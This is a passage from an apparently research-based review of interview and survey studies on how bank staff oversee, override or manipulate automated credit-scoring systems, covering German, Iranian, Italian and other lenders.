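Züger and colleagues first used published research to map the people and software involved in a loan application. They then held a roundtable with 13 experts from banks, credit bureaus, research, consumer groups and other organisations, and added roles to the map, such as the risk analyst and the audit team. The map still lacked inside knowledge, so they held 13 interviews with 19 people, sometimes interviewing several colleagues from one institution together.

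Ten of the 19 interviewees worked for lenders, in jobs including management, auditing and IT. The other nine included debt counsellors, legal experts, and representatives of SCHUFA and of BaFin, the German financial supervisor. This mix suits a study of how the whole process fits together, but it limits the number of interviewees who handle applications. Fewer than ten can have been front-desk advisers or risk analysts at a lender, and Züger and colleagues do not give the number.

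### Green, yellow and red

A German customer can apply for a loan online, in a branch or through an outside adviser. The bank's software combines an internal rating with an external credit score, usually SCHUFA's. Managers set the rules that turn these figures into a recommendation, and IT staff program them.

A green light means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and a red light means they should refuse it. A yellow light means the rules give no clear answer, so the loan officer must contact the risk analyst, who can consider further criteria. Banks call this the four-eyes principle because two people look at the case. The electrician's estimated risk of 15% falls within the referral band in her example, so it would produce a yellow light.

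An expert in credit risk management told Züger and colleagues that people make the decisions, even though regulation requires banks to use a rating. The expert gave the example of an analyst who approves a loan despite a poor rating or refuses one despite a good rating. This describes the analyst's job fairly, but the outcome for an ordinary applicant with a green or red light follows from rules that managers had already written.

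Staff can also bypass the automated recommendation and process an application by hand, but it is less clear who may do this. Züger and colleagues write that front-desk employees, and especially risk analysts, have a mandate to override the system. According to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary for general readers from the institute where most of the researchers work, front-desk staff can see the score but have no authority to decide clear cases, except through special solutions in individual cases. The two accounts are compatible if an adviser may declare a case special but may not reverse a red light just because they disagree with it. Much would then depend on which cases the bank accepts as special, and Züger and colleagues report no written test for that.

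### Loans that staff processed by hand

Bankers used this manual route in the two cases they described most fully, the couple living on severance pay and the parents on parental leave. The adviser who described the severance case said that staff can overrule the system's negative result. The parental-leave loan happened almost by accident, as the banker would never have expected the bank to make such a home loan until someone else found the parents' situation understandable and suggested doing everything manually.

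The two English versions of the interview differ on who the other employee was. In the study, the banker "had an employee" who made the suggestion, so a subordinate may have proposed the exception. In HIIG's summary, the banker spoke to a caseworker, so a colleague in processing may have granted it. Either way, the loan depended on a conversation between two employees, and another branch might have refused the same parents.

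Züger and colleagues consider such exceptions important for equal treatment because the standard process would have judged these applicants wrongly. But the exceptions also create inequality, since they help only applicants who meet an employee willing to make one, and people who apply online may not meet any employee. Züger and colleagues warn that as automation spreads, applicants may become the only people who enter information, so the outcome would depend on how well they fill in the form.

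The interviews also do not show how common these cases are. If one application in 5,000 needs manual processing, a small specialist team could handle all of them, but if one in 50 does, the problem is probably the form itself.

### Seven influences on the decision

From the interviews and their map of the process, Züger and colleagues derived seven factors that influence what advisers and analysts decide.

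| Factor | Who is affected | Possible effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact with applicants | advisers | conversation brings out input errors and unusual circumstances |
| Freedom to decide | analysts | they can reassess the case instead of following the recommendation |
| Understanding of the scoring system | both | staff who know its limits can tell when to challenge it |
| Incentives | both | rewards for accuracy encourage caution; rewards for loan volume encourage risk |
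| Error culture | both | staff who fear blame may follow the recommendation |
| Experience | both | decisions are faster, and may be better or worse |
| View of their own profession | both | staff who trust their expertise depart from the recommendation more often |

Error culture is how a bank defines and handles mistakes. A bank that counts only defaults as mistakes gives staff no reason to report unfair refusals. It also matters whether colleagues can discuss the system's weaknesses openly.

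Only advisers have personal contact with applicants, but the freedom to decide belongs mainly to analysts, so the employee who hears a customer's explanation usually can't act on it. In the electrician's case, the adviser would hear about the broken wrist and form an impression of her honesty, and would then have to persuade an analyst who has never met her. The analyst could read the maintenance contracts but would have only the adviser's word that she seemed honest, which is the difficulty Stein's theory describes between a branch and head office. A process designed to bring in human judgement can therefore lose much of the soft information before anyone uses it.

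The seven factors are better read as hypotheses than as measured effects, because Züger and colleagues do not estimate how strongly each one changes decisions. For example, they discuss incentives but do not describe any bank's actual bonus scheme. They also caution that giving analysts more freedom does not by itself lead to better decisions.

Züger and colleagues list seven further technical factors, including the quality of the data and the design of the screen. One is whether the bank records and corrects the system's mistakes. If it doesn't, staff may lose confidence in the system and stop following its good recommendations too.

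### Staff who misjudged the software, and each other's judgement

Some staff who used the German systems daily mistook the systems' fixed rules for AI. Züger and colleagues were surprised that even experts directly involved in lending sometimes greatly overestimated what the software could do. HIIG warns that such misunderstandings can lead to uncritical acceptance or excessive doubt.

The confusion matters because the two kinds of software give an officer different grounds for deferring to a red light. If a learning model gives the severance couple a poor score, past borrowers with similar data probably defaulted more often. If a rule-based system gives them a red light because they have no current income, the result reflects a policy chosen by managers, who may never have checked how couples with severance pay repay their loans. An officer who believes that the software has learned from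 thousands of customers will treat that policy as evidence. The German systems do combine policy with a statistical estimate, though, because they also use the SCHUFA score.

Managers can also change a rule as soon as they accept that it is wrong, whereas correcting a learning model requires enough relevant cases and refitting.

The adviser who described colleagues refusing an entire sector after one default raised a different problem, a conflict between two human judgements. The adviser saw nothing wrong with the customer, but someone else in the credit department objected, and the less informed judgement prevailed. The customer ran a business, so the case may fall outside the consumer lending that Züger and colleagues set out to study. The adviser did not conclude that a machine should decide, and said that a machine would not be influenced by such impressions, which could be an advantage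 or a disadvantage.

Another interviewee said that someone with ten years in the job quickly knows where to look in a file. That may well be true, but the colleague who remembered the default was also drawing on experience. An employee may feel no difference between a prejudice formed from one bad loan and a skill formed from hundreds. The bank can only tell them apart by counting cases, and it gets no new cases from a sector it refuses to lend to.

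### Why practitioners in Tehran want both

Sabbar and Habib Zadeh Khiyaban interviewed electronic banking professionals from public and private banks, including loan officers, risk analysts, compliance staff and data scientists. Several worked with machine learning models. One private bank's models used customers' mobile phone activity, digital payments and online shopping as well as conventional financial data. An officer who overrides the system at such a bank is departing from a statistical estimate, not just from a manager's rule as in Germany.

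The interviewees were enthusiastic about much of this technology. A senior risk analyst said checks that once took several hours, such as reading bank statements line by line and phoning employers, now took minutes. A compliance officer recalled someone who had applied at three branches under slightly different names, with altered employment letters. The software linked the applications by their internet addresses, locations and wording, which no single officer could have compared.

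One loan officer valued the model's consistency because some colleagues are stricter than others and mood can affect a decision. Another interviewee called AI "a shield" against pressure to approve well-connected customers, because staff can point to a score and a clear threshold.

Even so, the great majority favoured a hybrid arrangement. One experienced loan officer gave the example of a customer whose account looks unstable because the business is seasonal or takes payment in cash. The officer added that a model does not account for informal guarantees or a person's reputation in the community.

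These examples support human judgement to different degrees. Seasonal income is hard information, and a model with two or three years of account data could learn to recognise it. A relative's unwritten promise to cover missed instalments is not in any database, so a loan officer who knows the family has an advantage over the model. Informal work and cash payments are common in Iran, which may make such knowledge more useful in Tehran than at a German bank with years of salary payments on file.

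Poor records are another reason for Iranian banks to have a person check the file. A senior risk analyst said branches spell the same customer's name differently, fields such as income are often empty, and some customers have more than one profile. If a customer's existing loan is under one profile and the new application is under another, the model may underestimate their debts. Someone who knows the customer could notice this, although the bank would do better to merge the profiles.

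A data scientist who builds models for retail lending argued that a properly trained officer can react sooner than a model to a change in the economy or in government policy. This argument carries some weight because the speaker was admitting a weakness in their own work. But a central rule can often deal with such changes, as in the example of the bakeries.

Interviewees also spoke about how customers feel. A branch officer at a state-owned bank said that people feel helpless when a machine rejects them, but respected when an employee listens and explains the reason, even if the outcome is the same. This argument justifies human contact but not the power to override the score, since the benefit doesn't depend on changing the outcome.

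A related concern was who would answer for a mistake. A legal compliance officer said that a manual decision leaves a signature, a form and a justification, while an AI system sometimes produces only a score. Adding a credit officer to the process solves this only if that officer has their own reasons to record.

### Referral at some banks, rank at others

The interviewees wanted consistent decisions, but they also wanted officers to be able to make exceptions, and every exception makes decisions less consistent. Some banks in Tehran handle this conflict much as the German banks do. Their software automatically approves low-risk applicants and rejects high-risk ones, and staff review borderline or complex applications. Other banks use AI mainly for a first screening, so officers can concentrate on larger or more ambiguous loans.

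A mid-level manager said that the bank did not trust AI to make final decisions but used it to filter out the obvious approvals and rejections. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because a rejection at the filter stage is final if nobody reopens the applicant's file.

At other banks, seniority matters more than the score. A loan officer at a large public bank said that the bank approves a loan if the manager wants to, even when the system recommends refusal. An employee at a regional branch of a commercial bank described three levels of review even when the model recommends approval, and said anyone higher up can overturn the result. Software that prepares a file in minutes may therefore do little to shorten the customer's wait.

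Interviewees gave several reasons why managers disregard the system. Some managers, after twenty or thirty years in banking, believe they judge customers better than a machine does. Some fear that the system's errors would reflect badly on them. Few senior people understand how the models work, and staff at all levels worry about their jobs and standing. Resistance was strongest in the state-owned banks.

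One data scientist described a risk model that had outperformed the bank's old scoring system in every test. The credit committee asked whether the new model was safe and legal and whether it could make mistakes, then kept the old system. The committee preferred the scoring system it knew to a new one, which is not quite algorithm aversion. Its questions were reasonable, and the only account of the tests comes from someone who helped build the new model.

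Managers can have good reasons for caution. A data scientist at a bank's financial-technology subsidiary said that an internal audit had found a model giving systematically lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes in poorer neighbourhoods. The team redesigned parts of the model but found the problem hard to remove completely. The audit's finding supports the view that a bank needs people to examine the whole portfolio as well as individual files.

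In other cases, officers overturned a refusal because the system's reasoning was unclear or conflicted with the bank's usual criteria. But an unclear explanation is not evidence that the applicant will repay, so it does not change the estimated risk. The officer may still be right to hold back a refusal that the bank cannot justify to the customer, but should look for new information before approving the loan.

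Managers' power to overrule the score also weakens the protection that one interviewee saw in it. A junior officer can cite the threshold when refusing a well-connected customer, but the customer can then go to the manager, who can ignore the threshold. If the manager approves a loan like the electrician's at an estimated risk of 30%, with no new evidence, the bank loses 940 on average. In the loan records, this favour would look the same as an override by someone who had visited the business and found good reason to lend.

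### The missing override rules

A written policy could separate these cases, but many of the banks in Tehran did not have one. A compliance officer asked whether staff could or should override the model, and when they should send a case for manual review. Sabbar and Habib Zadeh Khiyaban add that banks need to decide how staff document an override and what happens when the person and the system disagree. Some banks had begun to write such rules. Several interviewees also wanted audit trails and training, so that branches would handle similar cases alike.

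Suppose an officer wants to lend to a seasonal trader with an estimated risk of 15%, and the manager wants to refuse. If the bank has no rule for settling such disagreements, the manager wins because of rank. Unless the bank also records both opinions and the evidence behind them, nobody can later work out whether officers or managers tend to be right.

A senior risk manager said Iran's central bank had issued no concrete rules on AI in lending, so each bank was experimenting. One bank paused its rollout of a machine-learning score after its lawyers raised concerns about how regulators might react. Other interviewees said regulators had informally hinted at approval or disapproval.

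Conditions are very different in the United States, at least in testing for discrimination. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. They found that regulated lenders always had a required procedure for testing models for discrimination, although the details varied widely. Many lenders check whether any input, such as a postcode, is closely correlated with a characteristic such as race. Black and colleagues identify supervisors' examinations as the main reason that lenders do this testing. This suggests that Iranian banks would be more likely to write and follow override rules if someone inspected them.

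### When the Tehran interviews took place, and how many agreed

The date of the Tehran study is uncertain. The journal lists the article as accepted on 2 April 2021 and places it in the spring 2021 issue. But the reference list includes an article from the third issue of another journal's 2021 volume, which would normally appear after April, and the study's digital identifier contains the year 2022. The authors may have updated their references after acceptance, or the issue may have come out later than its cover date, and either would be harmless.

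A bigger problem is that Sabbar and Habib Zadeh Khiyaban do not say when they held the interviews. A complaint about fifteen-year-old computer systems means something different in 2019 than in 2022. It is safest to treat the interviews as testimony from around the start of the 2020s, not as a description of Iranian banks today.

Sabbar and Habib Zadeh Khiyaban also do not say how many people held each view. They write that the "vast majority" supported a hybrid arrangement, and they call this a "consensus" in their conclusion. With 38 interviewees, a vast majority might mean 30 or 37. If eight people disagreed, it would be useful to know whether they were data scientists who wanted full automation or loan officers who wanted no AI at all.

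Loan officers may favour human review because it protects their jobs. Electronic banking staff have reasons to promote technology, so their support for human review is more persuasive than the same opinion from branch staff alone. A count by job title would have shown how much of the support came from each group.

### Interviews in other countries

A digital credit analyst at a bank gave a similar account to Junaedi, Renaldo and colleagues (2024), who studied lenders in Southeast Asia for *Credit Risk Prediction Model Using Artificial Intelligence in Digital Financial Systems*. The analyst said that the bank never fully automates approvals, and that human review matters most for new customers and large loans. The study is weak evidence. The researchers describe their methods in the future tense and only estimate the number of respondents, at 15 to 25, so it is unclear how many people they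 interviewed.

The case for reviewing new customers is less obvious than for reviewing large loans. The model has little data on a new customer, but the officer has no history with them either. A review can still uncover false documents or missing facts.

For *The algorithm is not an oracle*, Moiso (2023) observed employees assessing mortgage applications in five branches of two banks in Italy, sitting at a desk next to them. The observation totalled 16 months, spread over a longer period from 2008. Moiso found that branch staff tried to negotiate the automated assessment when it did not match their own view of the customer.

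Their efforts had limits. Almost all the young people who obtained mortgages had a permanent job or parents who could guarantee the loan. Young workers on temporary contracts with no guarantor were more often excluded, even when their income was similar. Employees who are free to dispute the score may still be unable to help a group that is considered unsuitable under the bank's criteria.

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) supports the complaint in Tehran about unexplained scores. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 finance professionals, mostly in Europe, and asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. The participants included developers, project managers, analysts and executives, but none had the title of loan officer. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions for using a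 system. Ease of understanding then determined whether colleagues would adopt it.

One developer built a credit model for a bank in Asia that used data such as how often customers logged into the bank's app. The developer showed business colleagues charts of how much each fact had raised or lowered a score. The colleagues could not follow the charts because they were used to regression coefficients, so the developer sorted the effects into simple verbal categories. According to the developer, the bank's credit card customer base later grew by 40%, within the level of risk the bank accepted.

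Some participants now use language models to turn such technical explanations into plain sentences. Another participant warned that the text may have little to do with what went into the calculation. An officer who overrules a score because its explanation seems strange may therefore be rejecting a good estimate that the language model explained badly.

Practitioners' accounts of which models regulators allow conflict with other evidence. Two project managers at a bank told Evite and colleagues that the ECB and the EBA do not allow opaque models, such as neural networks or complex combinations of decision trees, in decision-making. But Singh and colleagues found that models built from decision trees were the main type for credit scoring at 13 European banks. Dutch supervisors told Kuiper and colleagues that in principle they do not restrict particular types of AI, although laws on lending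 and bank capital limit the choice in practice. The project managers may have been thinking of the models that banks use to calculate capital, which face stricter requirements.

Kuiper and colleagues suggest how such beliefs can persist. Banks do not develop a model if they are unsure whether the supervisor will accept it, and supervisors wait to see a model in use before they say what is acceptable. Bank employees can reliably describe what their own bank avoids, but they are less reliable on whether the law requires the bank to avoid it.

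### Remembered successes and interested witnesses

Interviews are a good way to find out how a decision really happens. A database of loans would not show that the parents' mortgage began with a chance conversation, or that a manager in Tehran overruled the score because nobody could stop it. But to judge whether an override was right, a researcher needs to know the estimated risk at the time and what the borrower did afterwards. Züger and colleagues acknowledge that comparing human oversight with full automation was beyond their study's scope.

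Stories of successful exceptions cannot fill this gap, even if they are all true. The loan officer in Tehran who spoke about informal guarantees also recalled customers the AI had rejected who became some of the bank's best borrowers. Suppose an adviser has overridden the system to approve ten applicants, each with a 15% risk of default, based on impressions unrelated to repayment. The chance that all ten repay is 0.85^10, or about 20%. Among twenty such advisers, about four could truthfully tell a researcher that their exceptions had always worked out.

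Interviewees also have a personal stake in how AI is judged. A loan officer in Tehran said that being told a machine can do the job better, faster and more cheaply touches on "identity, status, and control". Someone in that position may sincerely overrate what loan officers contribute. Other interviewees have the opposite interest, since a data scientist gains if the bank adopts the new model and a digital banking executive gains if the programme looks successful.

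People can be less frank when they are interviewed with colleagues. Kuiper and colleagues always spoke to at least two employees of an organisation at once, and some of the German interviews were also joint. An adviser is unlikely to criticise the credit department in front of someone who works there. Kuiper and colleagues also let interviewees check and add to the written reports, which corrects misunderstandings but gives people a chance to soften what they said.

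Failures are especially likely to go unmentioned in interviews. Evite and colleagues accept that they could not verify what people told them, and that their results may be missing abandoned projects and unreported compliance problems. In Italy, branch employees were nervous about showing Moiso any documents that revealed how the bank worked, because they feared reprisals from their superiors. An employee with that fear has little reason to tell a visiting researcher about an override that broke the bank's rules or ended in default.

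## Interviews at a bank where staff can no longer overrule the system

Some employees of a large German bank told researchers how they got round its rules. Other German banks let staff handle special cases by hand, but this bank had taken away its own staff's power to overrule its credit system. In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) refer to the bank and the system by the pseudonyms Main Finance and CleverLoan. During 2019 they interviewed 39 loan consultants (the bank's term for loan officers), 14 of its managers and 11 people at the company that supplies the software, and also attended meetings and read internal reports.

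The interviews were held about two years after the bank made the change and three years before ChatGPT was released, so they are dated. Later fieldwork at what is almost certainly the same bank continued until January 2025.

### From advice to decision

Main Finance is a group of about 900 institutions with roughly 135,000 employees. Its supplier, AI Provider (another pseudonym), started with a tool that used fixed criteria to recommend decisions, and consultants could change or ignore its recommendations. They could no longer do so for private loans of up to USD 100,000 under the version of CleverLoan launched in 2017. Most of these loans are unsecured, and customers use them for renovations, holidays or cars.

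The consultant types in the customer's details, and CleverLoan retrieves data such as account balances and the SCHUFA credit record. Within minutes it approves or refuses the loan and sets the terms. The consultant then has to explain the result, using a guideline the system generates. Only a few people at AI Provider know how CleverLoan reaches its decisions, and they don't share this even with Main Finance's managers.

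Strich and colleagues write that CleverLoan learns and changes its own lending criteria. None of the 13 European banks at the ECB's workshops allowed a model to do this while in use. But the main example Strich and colleagues give suggests that people supervised CleverLoan more closely than this description implies. After the refugee crisis of 2015, repayment data indicated that people who had recently moved to Germany defaulted more often, and the system came to refuse anyone who had lived there for less than six months. The management board of AI Provider, the system's supplier, had to approve this criterion. People therefore still exercised judgement over lending, but they worked for the supplier and assessed lending rules rather than individual applicants.

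Strich and colleagues show what consultants lost through an invented customer, Tim, who wants USD 80,000 to renovate his house. His consultant, Sarah, has known him for years. Under the old process, she approves the loan even though he sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank. He receives the money after nearly four weeks. Under the new process, CleverLoan rejects his application within minutes because of his debts. The example also shows why a bank might want the change, since head office can't tell whether Sarah acted on knowledge or friendship.

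### What the bank wanted and what it reported

Main Finance automated these loans for several reasons. Online banks offered cheaper loans and processed applications in days, while Main Finance took weeks. The bank had too many front-desk staff and too few qualified loan consultants, and it wanted to keep its existing staff. It blamed its high default rate on consultants' inconsistent and subjective judgements. These problems were reducing its profit on small loans.

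According to Strich and colleagues, CleverLoan made decisions immediate, allowed front-desk staff to move into loan work, reduced defaults and raised profit. The study gives no figures for defaults or profit, and no comparison with branches that still decided by hand. The gain in speed is the most convincing, since one consultant said that an approved customer has the money within a day.

A lower default rate would not by itself show that the system judges applicants better, because a bank can also lower its default rate by refusing more people. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans like the electrician's, each earning 800 if repaid and losing 5,000 if not. If 60 borrowers default, the bank's profit is 452,000. If a stricter rule excludes 200 of the 1,000 borrowers, including 20 of the 60 who would have defaulted, the default rate falls from 6% to 5%, but profit falls to 408,000.

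Main Finance also reported higher profit, which counts against this explanation. But quicker decisions, less demanding staff training and extra sales could have raised profit even if CleverLoan was no better than the consultants at predicting default.

### A demotion for some, a promotion for others

Strich and colleagues studied how the change affected consultants' professional identity, or how they saw themselves as members of a profession. Those who had granted loans before CleverLoan had been proud of the job. One compared it to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. After the change, another felt "more like a data entry assistant". These consultants had to announce decisions they disagreed with and couldn't explain, and felt colleagues respected them less.

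AI Provider's former chief executive said that consultants had defined themselves by their power to decide alone on loans of a million euros. This remark is better evidence of the mood than of what the consultants lost, because it comes from the supplier and the sum is more than ten times the largest loan CleverLoan decides.

The second group had worked at the front desk or reception, or were new to the bank. Many could not have become loan consultants under the old requirements, but with CleverLoan a short training course was enough. A former service employee liked that the system decides, "and thus you can't actually make mistakes". Both groups now had the same job description and did the same work, but the first group compared it with deciding loans, while the second compared it with filling in transfer forms.

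Strich and colleagues identify previous lending experience as the critical difference between the groups. They do not report how many consultants were in each group, or how many disagreed with the rest of their group. More experienced consultants also tend to be older and more senior, which could affect how they respond to any new system.

The German setting matters too, because labour law there often prevents employers from dismissing staff or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks. Main Finance did not intend to lay off its consultants. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Bank Workers Feel Unmoored as CEOs Talk AI-Related Cuts* relayed a Bloomberg report that chief executives' comments about AI-related layoffs had made bank workers uneasy, including some in senior jobs, though the report was not specifically about loan staff. Consultants who fear dismissal may react differently from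 those who mainly fear losing status.

### How each group made the job its own

Strich and colleagues found four ways experienced consultants protected their role. One was to approach customers before they asked for help. CleverLoan alerts the consultant when a customer misses a payment or applies for a loan elsewhere. After one alert, a consultant invited the customer in and arranged a new loan from Main Finance that combined the customer's debts.

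Experienced consultants also shifted the conversation towards other products, such as savings plans and retirement provision, where CleverLoan had less influence. Both responses suited the bank, though spending less time on credit and more on sales changes the consultant's job.

Third, some experienced consultants stressed their superiority over the newcomers. One said that the new colleagues would be helpless if the system went offline, which is plausible. The same consultant claimed that experienced staff could also look more closely at why the system had refused a loan. This is harder to believe, because they had no access to its criteria either. Finally, some experienced consultants altered the data they entered.

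The newcomers strengthened their position in three ways. They passed responsibility to the system by showing the customer the refusal, which one of them found "much nicer" than a long discussion. They followed the guideline's explanations and illustrations so that customers would at least feel well advised. And they asked AI Provider's staff questions by live chat or video, which meant they didn't have to admit to colleagues that they didn't know something.

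All this made the newcomers more confident, but it did not teach them to judge credit. One admitted having trouble explaining some refusals convincingly. The live chat may even have slowed their learning, since they could put questions to the supplier instead of discussing them with experienced colleagues.

### Changing the facts to change the answer

One experienced consultant said that CleverLoan shows a red result for someone who has lived in Germany for less than a year, but that changing one year to two "easily tricks the system" because it doesn't necessarily verify this information. The result may then turn green. Another consultant said that staff might do this because a customer seems nice, and perhaps subconsciously to get back some of their lost power.

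The consultant's one-year limit differs from the six months that Strich and colleagues give. AI Provider may have changed the rule, or consultants may have worked out an approximate version by trial and error.

Keeping the criteria secret did not prevent manipulation. Strich and colleagues note that earlier research had suggested employees are less willing to game an algorithm they understand less. But a consultant who can submit an application twice can find a field that changes the result without understanding the model. A viewpoint article from INFORMS (2025), an operations research association, likewise describes how employees concentrate on influencing the data when the algorithm is opaque.

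AI Provider noticed that consultants were manipulating data and introduced software to detect suspicious patterns. Its former chief executive said that the company can see when a consultant changes the data after a refusal, and knows that some of these changes correct honest mistakes. The company tolerates some manipulation. It usually does nothing if only one consultant is involved, but it responds to a cluster of cases in one branch. Main Finance bears any loss from manipulated loans, so AI Provider has less reason than the bank to stop them.

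The manipulation shows limited distrust on both sides. The consultants still used CleverLoan, but some trusted their own impression of a customer they liked more than a particular rule. The supplier treated changes made after a refusal as possible cheating. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's research, being allowed to make slight adjustments helped people accept a model. Main Finance did not allow even these, but some consultants made adjustments anyway.

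In practice, then, Main Finance still had a hybrid arrangement, but it had lost the record of officers' overrides. When an officer openly overrides a refusal, the file shows the estimated risk, say 15%, and the officer's reason. If the officer changes a field instead, the file might show a risk of 11% and a false fact, so the bank cannot later check whether the officer's judgement was good.

False entries can also make the model less accurate. Suppose 1,000 borrowers have lived in Germany for two years and 6% of them default. Consultants then enter 100 new arrivals, 20% of whom default, as two-year residents. The bank's data will show 80 defaults among 1,100 two-year residents, or 7.3%. A model fitted to these data would overestimate the default risk of people who really have lived there for two years.

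Some of the changes may have been justified. A newly arrived engineer with a permanent contract could be a good borrower for whom the residence rule gives the wrong result. *How AI is changing occupational roles, skills, and career paths* (2025), LMU's profile of Mayer, reports that attempts to game a bank's loan system exposed incorrect outputs, which the company then corrected using employees' knowledge, but it gives no example. Neither LMU nor Strich and colleagues report whether customers repaid the loans that consultants obtained for them through such changes.

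### Repeated entries and higher defaults

Loan records from an earlier period show the harm that altered data can do. Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied 242,011 consumer loan applications made to a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010 in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (2013). The bank's loan officers could not override a refusal, but could change the data and request a new rating. They earned a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, based on the number and terms of the loans they made, not on whether customers repaid. A risk management system stored every attempt, but most officers did not know this.

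Officers requested an average of 1.83 ratings per application. The ratings ran from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), and from January 2009 the bank refused anyone rated worse than 11. In May 2009, one officer entered an application for a EUR 4,000 loan four times.

| Attempt | Customer's existing debts, as entered (EUR) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,000 | rating 12, refused |
| 2 | 10,000 | rating 11, eligible |
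| 3 | 19,000 | worse than 11, refused |
| 4 | 10,000 | eligible, loan booked |

On the second attempt, the officer also raised the customer's monthly income from EUR 1,900 to 1,950. A single change to the debts could have been a correction, but going back to 10,000 after entering 19,000 looks as if the officer was searching for a figure the system would accept.

Berg and colleagues tested whether this was part of a pattern. The number of attempts jumped for applications that had just missed the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11, the jump moved to the new cut-off. Officers who had made few loans in recent months made more attempts, as did more experienced officers.

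Loans with one standard deviation more attempts had a default rate 10–15% higher, after allowing for differences between loans, customers and officers. At a bank where 4% of borrowers default, that would mean a rate of 4.4–4.6%. This suggests that officers were not mainly correcting errors, which should have made the ratings more accurate. Defaults were also higher when officers had made their attempts in quick succession.

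In the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity (its profit as a share of shareholders' capital) by 1.5 percentage points.

These results do not transfer directly to Main Finance. Strich and colleagues do not describe the bonuses there, and the consultants spoke of sympathy and lost authority, not of money. An officer paid by volume has a reason to alter any application that fails, whereas a sympathetic consultant alters only some. But sympathy for a customer is also poor evidence that the customer will repay.

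A bank that abolishes overrides therefore still has to control the data staff enter. It can check important fields against documents before paying out the loan, and keep every version of an application. Berg and colleagues conclude that banks must either remove skewed incentives or have reliable ways to detect false data. A formal route for exceptions might also help, because a consultant with good evidence could then use that evidence openly. None of these studies tested whether such a route reduces manipulation, and it would do little to stop an officer who manipulates data to earn a bonus.

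### Skills that consultants no longer use

*Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Benbya, Davenport and Pachidi, 2020) summarises another article on Main Finance, *Unintended Consequences of Introducing AI Systems for Decision Making* (Mayer, Strich and Fiedler, 2020). Employees felt they had lost competence and reputation, and found the system's decisions unpredictable. Senior managers saw staff losing critical thinking and expertise, and misusing the system. Mayer, Strich and Fiedler recommend ensuring that employees can still understand the lending process, guiding the change in their roles, making the system as explainable as possible and reconsidering excluded customer groups.

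The evidence for a loss of skill comes from interviews, and nobody tested whether consultants had become worse at assessing loans. Strich and colleagues use "deskill" mainly to mean that the job now requires less skill, which can happen immediately. An experienced consultant's ability would probably fade more slowly, while a newcomer who has never decided a loan has no ability to lose. A bank could measure the difference by testing both groups on old applications with known outcomes and repeating the test a few years later.

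The loss could become serious as experienced staff retire. Main Finance was already short of qualified consultants, partly because its workforce was ageing. Strich and colleagues warn that employees without lending knowledge may not notice the system's errors, and suggest that experienced consultants train and supervise these employees.

EU consumers' new right to a review and the AI Act's coming oversight duties make it harder for a bank to do without people who know how to judge a loan. In 2019, Main Finance's consultants had no authority to reverse a decision, and many newcomers would have lacked the competence to do so. A small central team could handle reviews and oversight, but its members would need that skill.

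### Made-up reasons for refusals

*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) describes what loan consultants tell customers about decisions the consultants cannot change or understand. Mayer studied a German bank from January 2019 to January 2025, interviewing 55 loan consultants and 15 customers and observing work on about 31 days. The bank has about 135,000 employees and handed its loan decisions to an AI tool in 2017. Both details match Main Finance, the bank in the earlier study. The research probably includes some of the earlier study's interviews, so it extends that study but does not independently confirm it.

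When the tool refuses a loan, it gives the consultant a bulleted list of reasons, which could be baffling. One consultant described a customer with an above-average income and no debts who was refused because of an "unstable financial situation". Many consultants hid the list from customers, for instance by not turning the screen towards them, and gave reasons based on their own experience. One found it convenient to blame inflation or currency markets for a new income threshold, asking, "How should the customer know?"

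In one meeting Mayer observed, a consultant blamed a refusal on the customer's credit history. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted there must be a negative entry he didn't know about. A customer who believes this may spend weeks looking for an entry that doesn't exist and leave the real reason for the refusal unaddressed. Such an explanation also falls short of the Court of Justice's February 2025 ruling, which requires a company to describe the procedure it actually applied.

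This secrecy contrasts with the openness of the newcomers of 2019, who were happy to show customers the system's refusal. Mayer and colleagues do not separate experienced consultants from newcomers, so the experienced staff may have done most of the hiding. Consultants told the researchers they wanted to prove that seeing a personal adviser still had value.

The study also covers a plant-breeding company where an AI tool had taken over seed sorting. At first, the sorters gave made-up reasons too, such as colour. But the supply managers who received the seeds kept asking for details, so the sorters studied the machine's images and learned to explain its results. The managers came to rely on the sorters' advice more than before.

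Bank consultants received little feedback of this kind, because most customers apply for a loan only once or a few times over several years. Customers who doubted an explanation tended to accept it politely, and some considered trying another bank. A bank could provide this feedback itself by comparing consultants' explanations with the reasons on the tool's page.

By Mayer's last visit in 2025, managers had begun to worry. One said that if customers felt the technology did everything, they might see no value in a bank with branches and personal advisers, and might find it easier to go straight to a digital bank. Main Finance had introduced CleverLoan partly to stop customers leaving for online banks.

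## Surveys of loan staff, lenders and borrowers

Researchers can test a worry like that of the German bank's managers by asking thousands of people the same question in a survey. Companies and researchers have surveyed borrowers and senior managers about AI in lending several times, but few surveys cover the staff who decide loans, and even fewer include questions for them about AI.

### Loan staff

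Goyal, Garg and Malik (2025) surveyed bank professionals who routinely use AI to assess risk and fraud, to find out what makes them intend to keep using it. They used structural equation modelling, which combines questionnaire answers into concepts such as "attitude" and estimates how strongly the concepts are related. Respondents who found the AI easy to use had a better attitude towards it, but ease of use had no direct effect on their intention to keep using it.

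Ease of use could still affect the intention to continue indirectly, through attitude. To use invented numbers, if one extra point for ease of use raised attitude by 0.5 points, and one extra point for attitude raised the intention by 0.4, then one extra point for ease of use would raise the intention by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points, even with no direct effect. The finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed put more weight on ease of understanding, which is different because an officer may find a screen simple to operate and still be unable to explain the score on it.

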